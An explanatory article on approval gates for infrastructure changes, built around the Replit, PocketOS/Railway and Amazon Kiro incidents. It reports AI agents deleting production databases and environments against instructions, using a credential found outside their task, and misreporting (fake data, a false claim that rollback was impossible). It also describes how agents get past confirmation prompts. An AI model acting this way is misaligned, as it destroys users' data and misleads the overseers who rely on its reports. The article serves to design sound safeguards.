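# Approval Gates for Infrastructure Changes Made by People and AI Agents

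## What an approval gate is and when it binds the requester

An approval gate blocks a change to a running computer system until someone other than the requester agrees to it. Companies put gates in front of production, the live systems and data their customers depend on. The idea is older than computers. Banks have long required two signatures on large payments so that a second person can stop a mistake or theft by the first.

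Most changes to production are easy to reverse. If a new version of a web page is broken, an engineer can restore the old one, and few customers notice. Gates are worthwhile mainly for destructive operations, which remove data or services and are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a customer database.

For decades, requests came from people or from scripts that people had written. They may now come from agents, which are AI models that can run commands or call other systems as well as produce text. Agents work quickly, often with the full access of whoever started them, and they can generate a fluent reason for any command. A gate that opens for a good enough reason is therefore a poor control on agents, and it was never a very good one on people.

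### One change on its way to production

Suppose Ines, a developer at an online shop, asks an agent to clear old test orders out of the shop's database, and the agent writes a two-line script to do it. Ines and the agent are both requesters of this change, because the term covers whoever starts a change, including a person who instructs an agent to make it.

The script goes to the shop's deployment system, the software that applies changes to production. The system holds the script and notifies the people who may approve changes to the order database. One of them, Tomas, reads the script, tries it on a copy of the data and approves it. He is the approver, a person with authority to allow the change who did not request it. The deployment system then checks for a valid approval, finds Tomas's, and runs the script. The component that makes this check and refuses to run the change without an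 approval is the enforcement point.

People tend to forget the enforcement point because the approval is the part they see. Tomas's approval is only a record and does nothing to the database. The orders are safe because the enforcement point will not act without that record, and because neither Ines nor the agent has a password that would let them bypass it. Without the enforcement point, the requester could run the script at any time, even if the shop kept its review page and written policy.

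### Replit, July 2025: an instruction in place of a gate

Replit's service lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, a practice nicknamed "vibe coding". Its agent writes the code and runs the commands. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software founders, spent about nine days building an application this way. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces his posts from delight at a first prototype on 12 July to complaints six days later about fake data and fake reports. Replit then deleted his production database.

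By that point Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that his instructions ruled out going ahead without human approval. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes another of his directives, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The company's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. (The Register prints Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings beside a different complaint, a database of 4,000 fictional people, so what exactly the capitals forbade is a little unclear.)

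The agent nonetheless ran destructive commands against the live database and removed 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated an apology saying it had "panicked" at empty query results. The press quoted this widely, but it deserves little weight as an explanation, because a language model asked for its reasons will generate plausible ones. The agent also claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, which proved false when Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

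Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated its claim that the deletion was irreversible. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as an automatic snapshot of the whole project, including connected databases. Replit had already documented that rollbacks include database changes, in a passage quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, and its wrong answer nearly prevented the recovery.

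Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the central fact. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post of 20 July in which he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

The freeze did not hold because it existed only as text in a conversation. Such text is part of a language model's input and makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. The platform then executes whatever command the model produces. At Replit in July 2025, nothing compared the command with the freeze before it ran, and the agent had a working connection to the live data because development and production shared a single database. SaaStr concedes that it had not realised this. Repeating the instruction or typing it in capitals may have lowered the odds of a violation,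 but it could not add the missing check. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools.

A better model would presumably obey more often, which is useful, but the safety of the live data would still depend on the model's output each time. A gate is meant to avoid that dependence.

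Replit's main repair was to separate development databases from production databases automatically, rather than to give the agent better instructions. The company began doing this over the weekend after the deletion, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the feature was in beta at the time. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risk to their code. That mode has since arrived, and Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes it as read-only. SaaStr doubted that it amounted to a real freeze. The doubt seems right, because a mode that a user switches on for one conversation is narrower than a rule that holds for every session and user until somebody with authority lifts it.

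The separation goes further today: according to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database at all. It reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that lags slightly behind the original. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, say by removing a column, the change reaches production only when the user publishes the application. At that point Replit flags anything that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy of production, and waits for the user to approve.

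### Four conditions

A gate binds the requester, whether a person, a script or an agent, if four things are true of it.

1. Every route to the change passes through the enforcement point.
2. The requester cannot issue the approval.
3. The approval covers this exact change, and lapses if anyone alters the change.
4. The requester cannot edit the rule or the list of approvers.

Replit did not meet the first condition in July 2025, and a system that meets it can easily stop doing so by accident. A forgotten administrator password or a backup tool with permission to overwrite can provide a way around the gate. Replit's guarantee now covers the production database that Replit manages. Its documentation notes that some applications use an outside database, with the connection details in the project's stored secrets. That setup may open a route that the guarantee does not cover. Emergency access,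 a logged way to skip a gate during an outage, also breaks the condition unless the enforcement point is configured to allow it.

If the second condition fails, the gate still appears to work, because the log shows approvals even though the requester wrote them. Whether an agent can approve its own requests usually depends on its credentials. An agent working in Tomas's logged-in session can approve anything Tomas can.

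Without the third, a requester can get approval for something harmless and run something else. This can happen without dishonesty, such as when an agent hits an error and edits the script to fix it after approval.

The fourth condition prevents requesters from bypassing the gate by changing its rule. Someone who cannot approve a change could otherwise get it through by adding a friendly account to the list of approvers or lowering the number of required approvals from one to zero. Changes to the rule therefore need their own gate, with approvers whom the requester did not choose.

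None of the four depends on how good the requester's reasons are. The requester gives those reasons to the approver, who may be convinced by them and may be wrong, but the enforcement point does not take them as input.

### The rule as a formula

The whole check fits on one line. Run change $c$ in environment $e$ at time $t$ only if

$$\left|\{\,a \in A_e \setminus R_c \;:\; a \text{ signed } (H(c),\, e,\, x) \text{ and } t < x\,\}\right| \;\ge\; k$$

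Here $A_e$ is the set of approvers for the environment (production, say), and $R_c$ is the set of people or agents who requested this change. The backslash removes the requesters from the set of approvers, so a requester's approval doesn't count. $H(c)$ is the hash of the change, $x$ is the time the approval expires, and $k$ is the number of approvals the company requires, which is at least one. The vertical bars count approvers rather than signatures, so an approver who signs twice counts once.

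A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, computes a 256-bit number from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same number. Changing a single character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. An approver who signs the hash of a change therefore in effect signs every character of it.

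A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a person. Each approver has a secret private key and a matching public key that can be shared. Tomas uses his private key to compute a signature from the message "this hash, production, valid until 18:00". Anyone with his public key can check that the signature matches the message, but nobody can produce it without his private key. If that key is in a readable file on a laptop where an agent runs, the agent can sign as Tomas, and the second condition no longer holds.

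Many working systems store a database row instead of a signature of this kind. The row records that Tomas, while logged in, approved a specific version at 10:00. It can satisfy the formula equally well, provided the requester cannot write to that database or use Tomas's login.

Now the shop's script. Tomas approved this version:

```
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE is_test = TRUE;
```

Suppose it removes 340 test orders, and that the shop only began marking orders as test or real in 2024, so the `is_test` field is empty for 61,000 older orders. The production list $A_e$ contains Tomas, Priya and Ines, and $k$ is 1. The requesters are Ines and the agent, which leaves Tomas and Priya as eligible approvers. At 10:00 Tomas signs the script's hash, $h_1$, for production, and his approval is valid until 18:00.

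At 14:00 the agent notices that a few test orders from 2023 would survive, because nobody ever marked them. It edits the second line:

```
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE is_test IS NOT FALSE;
```

In SQL, the language of most databases, an empty field is neither true nor false, so "not false" matches it. The new line matches the missing test orders and all the other orders from before 2024, so it would delete 61,340 rows.

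At 14:05 the agent submits the script. The enforcement point hashes it and gets $h_2$. Tomas's signature is genuine and has not expired, but it covers $h_1$. The set in the formula is therefore empty, and the script does not run because it needs one valid approval. Ines is on the list and can sign $h_2$, but her signature would not count because she is also in $R_c$. The change goes back to Tomas or Priya. They may still miss the problem, which is easy to miss. The gate only guarantees that one of them is shown the 61,340-row version before it runs.

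If a system instead attaches approval to a ticket number, the approval remains in place when the script changes. Ticket 4127, approved at 10:00, is still marked as approved at 14:05, even if someone has edited the script since.

The formula leaves some gaps. The enforcement point has to compute the hash itself, from the same copy of the file that it is about to run. If it accepts a hash from the requester, or fetches the file again after checking it, the file it runs may differ from the one approved. The hash also has to cover everything that determines what the change does. If a script downloads and runs a second script, the second script can change without affecting the first one's hash. The formula also lets an approved change run several times before it expires, which hardly matters for a deletion but matters a great deal for a refund. Including a serial number in $c$ and accepting each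 number only once prevents these repeats.

A harder limit is that the hash fixes the text of the change but not its effect, because production data keeps changing. A script that matched 340 rows in the morning may match more by the evening. An expiry time on the approval reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Where the conditions come from

The conditions mostly restate older work on computer security, the oldest of which dealt with requesters who already had legitimate access. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that the systems of the day could not withstand a malicious user who was entitled to run programs on them. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a "subject" to use an "object"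 against a list of what that subject may do. A subject could be a user or a program, and the panel considered it immaterial which, so the scheme applies to an AI agent without alteration.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The fourth condition above descends from the requirement that it be tamperproof, and the first condition from the requirement that it always be invoked. The report's example was a Honeywell computer of the period. Its hardware confined each program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The size requirement has no counterpart among the four conditions, but it is a good reason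 to prefer an enforcement point that evaluates one short formula over one that relies on another language model to assess whether the request seems reasonable.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, lists eight design principles that engineers still cite. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during recovery and maintenance, when people are most inclined to make exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, and wanted any remembered result updated when the authority behind it changes. An approval is a remembered result, which is why it needs the third condition and the expiry time.

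Separation of privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to Roger Needham, requires two keys held by different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the keys protect. If an agent deceives Ines, who holds one key, it still needs Tomas, who holds the other.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to rest on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access and a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which somebody notices. Lemkin's freeze on the Replit agent did the opposite, allowing the agent to do everything except what the text told it not to. The paper also argues that checking whether a user named O'Hara has access to file X is not enough, because he may be able to change who has access, or change who may change that. This is the fourth condition, and checking it can mean going up several levels of permission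 to reach someone the requester does not control.

The last piece is separation of duties, a rule from accounting that no one person may both request and approve the same change. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care less than armies do about who reads their data and more about who can falsify it, and they relied on this rule to prevent falsification. In a purchase, for instance, different people should order the goods, record their arrival and authorise payment, so that fraud requires at least two people to conspire. Neither separation of duties nor an approval gate protects against such a conspiracy.

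Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, replied to Clark and Wilson's version in 1990. They described a commercial product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that separated duties sensibly but broke Clark and Wilson's rules. They found those rules too rigid and favoured dynamic separation, which depends on what a person has already done with a particular transaction rather than on a permanent role. The formula above is also dynamic, since $R_c$ belongs to one change. A team of three could hardly work with permanent roles. Under the formula, Ines cannot approve the clean-up of the test orders, but she can approve a different change of Tomas's on Thursday.

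### Confirmation is not approval

In a confirmation, the requester restates their intent, for example by answering "Are you sure?" or by typing a database's name before deleting it. Confirmations help catch slips. IT Brew describes a scheduling agent for a sales team that displays each proposed meeting and asks whether the user is sure, to catch invitations to the wrong person. Similarly, someone who meant to delete the test database may notice the mistake when they have to type "production".

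In the formula, however, a confirmation does not count, because it comes from a member of $R_c$. It shows only that the requester intends the change. Even if the agent had followed Lemkin's directive to show all changes before implementing them, the result would have been similar, because one requester would have proposed changes for another to accept.

When the requester is an agent, the confirmation box also loses most of its protection against slips. Having to type something makes a person pause and look again, but an agent can fill in the text without rechecking the command. If the box requires the name of the database, the agent already has it from writing the command. If it requires a full sentence acknowledging that the deletion is permanent, the agent will write one. Many command-line tools even accept an option that answers "yes" in advance, and some programming interfaces delete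 at once without asking for confirmation.

Anderson observed in 1972 that commercial systems had controls "to contain accidents or errors" because their designers had assumed that nobody would try to get past them. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that a feature provides any security if it only prevents mistakes.

Replit's publishing step is harder to classify. The user approves database changes there, and the agent cannot make them in production by itself. The step therefore works as a gate on the agent but only as a confirmation for the user, who is also a requester because they told the agent what to build. Someone working alone has no second person to ask, so a strict reading of the formula would leave $A_e \setminus R_c$ empty and nothing would ever ship. Replit's arrangement seems a sensible compromise for such a user, though it depends on the user reading the warnings,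 and people read less carefully when they must answer many mostly harmless requests (approval fatigue).

A Replit user removes a production database by selecting a button labelled "Yes, Remove database". This is a pure confirmation, and Replit backs it with a soft delete, a deletion that can be reversed during a waiting period. A user who pressed the button by mistake has seven days to write to Replit's support staff before the data is permanently lost.

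## PocketOS and Railway: a deletion that needed no approval

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its live database on Railway, a cloud platform that rents out servers and storage. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted that database with a single command. Railway ran the command because it came with a valid credential, and didn't require anyone to approve it.

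PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the following day. Railway's side comes mainly from *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the command but disagree about the backups.

### From a staging task to a deleted database

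The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of PocketOS's systems, when it ran into a login credential that didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk where a hosted database keeps its files.

For that it needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends in place of a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, and had no idea that it could do anything else. The agent sent it to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform, with one instruction:

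```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

(Railway's API uses a query language called GraphQL, in which a mutation is an operation that changes something.) The deletion took nine seconds.

The instruction contains the ID of a volume but no environment, such as staging or production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, but the delete call applies to the whole volume. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent generated an explanation stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Even if that is accurate, nothing in the request could have limited the deletion to staging. Crane doesn't explain how the agent came to use the ID of a production volume during a staging task.

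Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

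More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had waited for an answer. By the time he wrote the post, his customers were working again with large gaps in their data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

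Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, while *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to 25 April. The 24th is almost certainly correct, because Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. He was writing the next day, Saturday the 25th.

### What happened to the backups

Crane wrote that the agent had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups, because Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab, however, says the API call set off a cascading delete, which also removes records that depend on the deleted item, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. He adds that Railway keeps its own offsite "disaster backups", whether or not a customer has set up backups.

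Crane was right about what a customer could see before the recovery. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The backups are copy-on-write, so each one shares unchanged data with the volume instead of duplicating it. This saves storage, but a backup that depends on the volume is little use once the volume is gone. In its guide to Postgres, a widely used database, Railway tells customers that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. For deletion it recommends logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents that the customer can store elsewhere.

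About a year earlier, the Railway user tlonny had asked for a fix to the same problem in the company forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. This user often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too.

A copy of PocketOS's data survived, so later summaries that report only the loss of all backups are misleading. One example is *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with AI-generated text. It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab mentions the recovery and the disaster backups without connecting them, and a reply on Railway's forum attributes the recovery to a snapshot. Either way, Crane could not see the copy or restore it himself, and for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether restoring it would work.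 A customer planning for a deletion should probably not count on such a copy.

### Why the written rules did not stop the call

Crane had given the agent safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. One rule, as the agent quoted it afterwards, prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of source code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, this rule did not cover the call to Railway, which was not a git command.

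In its reply to Crane, the agent extended the rule to cover volumes and listed the principles it had violated. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as testimony, but it is no better evidence than the Replit agent's apology. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis. At most, the reply suggests that the rules were in the model's input when it produced the command.

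As with Lemkin's freeze at Replit, a broader rule could not have blocked the command, because Railway's server received a token and a volume ID and had no access to the rules. In the last of his five demands to the industry, Crane likewise calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the checks in the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions.

Cooper also mentioned in the first reply to Crane that Railway has "evals" for this, meaning tests of how a model behaves. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, an assistant built into the dashboard. If Cooper meant those tests, they did not apply to another company's agent calling the API directly.

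### The dashboard waited 48 hours and the API did not

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of loss in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link to undo it. The API deleted volumes immediately, so Crane's complaint that nothing stood between an authenticated request and total data loss was true of the API but not the dashboard.

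Another customer discovered the difference on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. According to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Postgres database would not start because two volumes were attached to it at the same location. The customer used `volumeDelete` to delete one of them, but chose the wrong one, which contained the production data.

A Railway employee replied that the call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. He quoted the API documentation, which described the deletion as permanent. The behaviour Cooper thought impossible on 24 April was therefore documented, and his own staff had explained it to a customer that month. The thread does not establish that an agent was involved. A person could easily have made this mistake, and the API would have handled an agent's call the same way.

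The employee offered no recovery and did not mention disaster backups, and nobody in the thread reports getting the data back. PocketOS made the same API call later that month, and Railway recovered PocketOS's database. The reason for the different outcome may have been technical, or it may have been that Crane's post had spread widely online.

A Railway staff member, replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, explains that deletions made through the dashboard had a grace period, while the API offered a mutation without one. Railway had attached the safeguard to one route instead of to the deletion itself, so it failed the first condition for a gate, that every route pass through the enforcement point. This gap particularly exposes agents because they, like scripts, mostly use the API, while people mostly use the dashboard.

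### What each kind of token would have allowed

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits and the systems it can access. Abdelwahab lists four levels of scope, and PocketOS's token had the broadest. The table combines his list with descriptions from Railway's *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent*. The last column is an inference from these sources.

| Token | What it reaches | What the agent could have done with it |
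|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Delete any volume that Crane could delete, as happened |
| Workspace | One workspace, the area a team shares | Delete the production volume, if it was in that workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project | With a staging token, nothing in production; with a production token, possibly the same deletion |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user picks, in the role of viewer, member or admin | As a viewer, presumably only read; in a higher role, whatever a person in that role can do |

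OAuth is the system behind "log in with" buttons, in which a user grants an application limited access without giving it a password.

Crane claims that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root". He is wrong about environments, since project tokens are limited by environment. But he is largely right about operations, because none of the scopes in Railway's documentation covers only custom domains, which was all PocketOS wanted.

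If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a project token for them would have needed to cover the production environment, which presumably also held the production database. Even the narrowest suitable token might then have been able to delete the volume. The deletion might also have failed, because project tokens do not permit every operation within their scope. A Railway user, pascal, found that a project token could list a project's services but could not look up one of them directly. Limiting this token by operation would have been much safer than limiting it by environment.

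Railway also made it easy to end up with a broad token. Abdelwahab concedes that its token page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. In jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a Railway employee resolves a user's problem by recommending an account token in place of a workspace token, and the user replies that they hadn't known there was a difference. In mariocodesforfun's thread about read-only access, another user asks for read-only tokens for work with AI agents. A partial workaround in that thread is to invite a separate user with a limited role to create the token, because a token inherits its creator's access.

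Railway now advises agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. But in the same guidance, it tells coding agents on a user's own machine to use the command-line tool. After the recommended set-up, Railway shows the agent as "signed in as you", so the agent's access is no narrower than the user's.

Railway's alternative is a server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The server issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk, and lets the user choose which projects to share. With this server, the token that the agent found would not have been there. Abdelwahab also writes that an agent with a fixed set of tools cannot "go rogue", but that depends on what the tools can do. An agent with a tool that deletes volumes can still delete the wrong one.

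### What the 48-hour delay repairs, and what it costs

Railway's main fix, announced in its *Changelog #0288*, was to give API deletions the same 48-hour soft delete as dashboard deletions. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. If this had been in place in April, Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes, could have undone it the same afternoon.

Railway has told users who asked that it can't shorten the 48-hour delay, so an agent gains nothing by arguing for an exception. But no second person has to approve the deletion, which goes ahead unless somebody notices and objects. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. A missing production database is hard to overlook, but the deletion of a volume of old invoices that the accountant opens once a quarter could easily go unnoticed.

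Data can still be destroyed in other ways. In May 2026 muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a Postgres volume. According to the forum reply, a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but there was "no path forward" if the user had wiped the volume instead. Another customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost the bookings and financial records of a children's education business to a command run inside the database. This customer had read about the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but was told that Railway protects against deletion of the volume, which was still intact. An agent that finds a database password instead of an API token can therefore still destroy the same data immediately.

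The delay causes problems for people who do want to delete something. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes an anonymous user on Railway's free plan who deleted a service and tried to install a fresh copy. The old volume still counted towards the plan's storage limit, so Railway refused the new deployment, and the user had no way to force an immediate deletion.

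Confusion seems to be the more common drawback. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes trying to delete a volume left over from moving a database to another region. The command-line tool and the API both reported success, but the volume still appeared in the list, so meirelon repeated the deletion by several routes and then filed a detailed bug report. The first deletion had worked, and the volume was in its 48-hour window. As meirelon later pointed out, a message that the volume was queued for deletion would have cleared up the confusion at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

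In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) described having much the same problem in August. The user called the API repeatedly, attached the volume to a throwaway service, deleted that service, and finally asked Railway's staff to remove the volume by hand. The user also begged them not to touch the live production volume in the same project, which had a nearly identical name. Neither user lost anything, but it is risky for a safeguard to encourage repeated deletion attempts beside a live database. An agent that reads "deleted" and then finds the volume still listed might well try something more drastic.

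### Would a confirmation step have been enough?

Crane's first demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. His examples include typing the volume's name, a text message, an email and approval through a separate channel. These examples differ greatly in what they would have prevented.

Requiring an agent to type the volume's name would probably have achieved little, because the agent can look it up in Railway's list of volumes. Railway's command-line tool, which both people and agents use, already has a confirmation that is just as easy to get past. In version 5.6.1, the tool asks "Are you sure" before it deletes a volume, but a `--yes` option skips the question. When a program runs the tool without a person at the keyboard, the tool stops with an error message that recommends `--yes`, so an agent that follows the message gets past the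 confirmation on its second attempt.

The same tool also asks for a two-factor code, usually a short number from the user's phone, if the account has two-factor authentication on. An agent can't easily guess the code. But the tool checks it in a separate step, then sends a deletion request containing only the volume ID. A program that calls the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did, can apparently skip that check. For the code to help here, the server would have to require it before deleting anything.

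A message to Crane's phone is much more promising. The agent could not have answered it, and Crane, who had never wanted a deletion, would almost certainly have refused. Something similar seems to have worked with Railway's own agent, which stages destructive changes for the user to review. In May, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had erased a volume while investigating a crash. Based on the user's screenshots, Railway replied that the agent had only proposed the removal, that the changes showed as discarded, and that the data should still be there.

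In the PocketOS case, a confirmation would have been enough if it had gone to a person through a channel the agent could not use and the server had enforced it on every route. It would have helped antjanlaban less, because that customer believed the wrong volume was the right one and would quite possibly have confirmed the choice. A colleague with no stake in the repair might have checked which of the two volumes held the data, and catching such mistakes is what an approval adds to a confirmation.

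Railway does not appear to offer such an approval for deletions. Its workspace administrators can prohibit certain actions for other members, but the two policies that Abdelwahab lists concern public domains and network access. If Railway added one, it would probably have to limit the requirement to production volumes, because automated scripts rely on the API to act without waiting for a person. It would also have to prevent ordinary tokens from being used to approve deletions. An account token allows any API action that its owner may perform. If approving a deletion were one of those actions, the agent could have used the token it found both to request the deletion and to approve it.

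## Amazon: production changes made without a second person's approval

Unlike Railway, which had no approval step for deletions, Amazon normally requires engineers to get a second person's approval before they change production, according to press reports. Twice within three months, however, a change reportedly went ahead without it. The first, in December 2025, interrupted service in mainland China for a tool that tracks cloud spending. The second, in March 2026, temporarily stopped nearly all orders on Amazon's US store. Reports link an AI agent only to the first outage.

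Most of the public detail comes from the Financial Times, Business Insider and CNBC, which relied on unnamed employees and internal documents. Amazon has replied in short statements that dispute some points and do not address others.

### The Cost Explorer outage

On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people, that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. In mid-December, Kiro went on to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report.

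An environment is the set of servers, storage and settings that a service runs in. Deleting and rebuilding one is a reasonable way to clear a stubborn fault in staging, which customers don't use, but in production it takes the service down until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that Kiro did this through CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds environments from templates. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills and a sharp critic of Amazon's replies, gives no source for that detail.

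Amazon answered the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Quinn objects to the "one of 39", saying Cost Explorer went down across AWS's entire Chinese partition, which AWS runs separately from its other regions. AWS told The Decoder that the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China.

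TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. This central claim therefore still rests on anonymous sources, but Amazon did not dispute it in the long list of objections it published to the original article.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second recent outage, which involved the AI coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first told the newspaper that the second event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote publicly that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which division had the outage, and Amazon seems to accept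 that there was one.

Whether the engineer or the AI was to blame matters less for designing a gate than it did for Amazon's public relations. A deletion needs both a command and permission to run it. The newspaper's sources described where the command came from and Amazon described where the permission came from, so both accounts can be true.

Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. These claims are hard to assess because Amazon gave no figures and sells Kiro. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but might well not have tried.

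### How an agent inherits its operator's permissions

In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions. A person or program that takes on a role receives temporary credentials, and AWS checks each request made with those credentials against the role's permissions.

Suppose Ines from the online shop assumes an AWS role that can create and delete environments, then starts an agent in the same session. The agent's commands carry her credentials. If the agent sends a command to delete an environment, AWS checks that the role permits deletion and deletes it. The agent can do whatever Ines can do, although nobody decided that it should be able to delete environments.

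The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that in both incidents the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes normally require. Amazon's own explanation is consistent with this report. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". If the engineer did not know how much the role allowed, they could not have known how much Kiro could do. Crane had likewise misjudged how much the PocketOS token allowed.

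Letting an agent inherit its operator's permissions is convenient because it requires no setup. But people often have far more access than they use. An engineer may have permission to delete an environment for years without using it. The risk is small while the engineer works by hand, but it grows when an agent starts trying possible fixes in the same session.

Amazon pointed to a safeguard in Kiro, which by default asks for authorisation before it takes any action. The engineer who gave Kiro the task answers these requests, so this is a confirmation and not an approval. It could still have helped, since the engineer might have refused a request to delete a production environment, but Amazon has not said whether the engineer saw one. The senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests, but does not prove, that they had switched the requests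 off or allowed the actions in advance. Users configure which actions Kiro can take, so the requester controls the safeguard, and it fails the fourth condition for a gate.

A rule requiring a second person's approval would have constrained Kiro only if AWS had applied it to the role Kiro was using, for direct commands as well as for changes sent through the deployment system. One way to do this is to remove the permission to change production from engineers' roles and give it to the deployment system's role. Engineers, and any agents in their sessions, can then only propose changes, and the deployment system applies each one after it finds a valid approval. Another way is to let the engineer's role delete something only while an approval for that particular deletion exists. In both designs, the platform need not distinguish between requests from people and requests from agents. Kyler Middleton,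 an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not".

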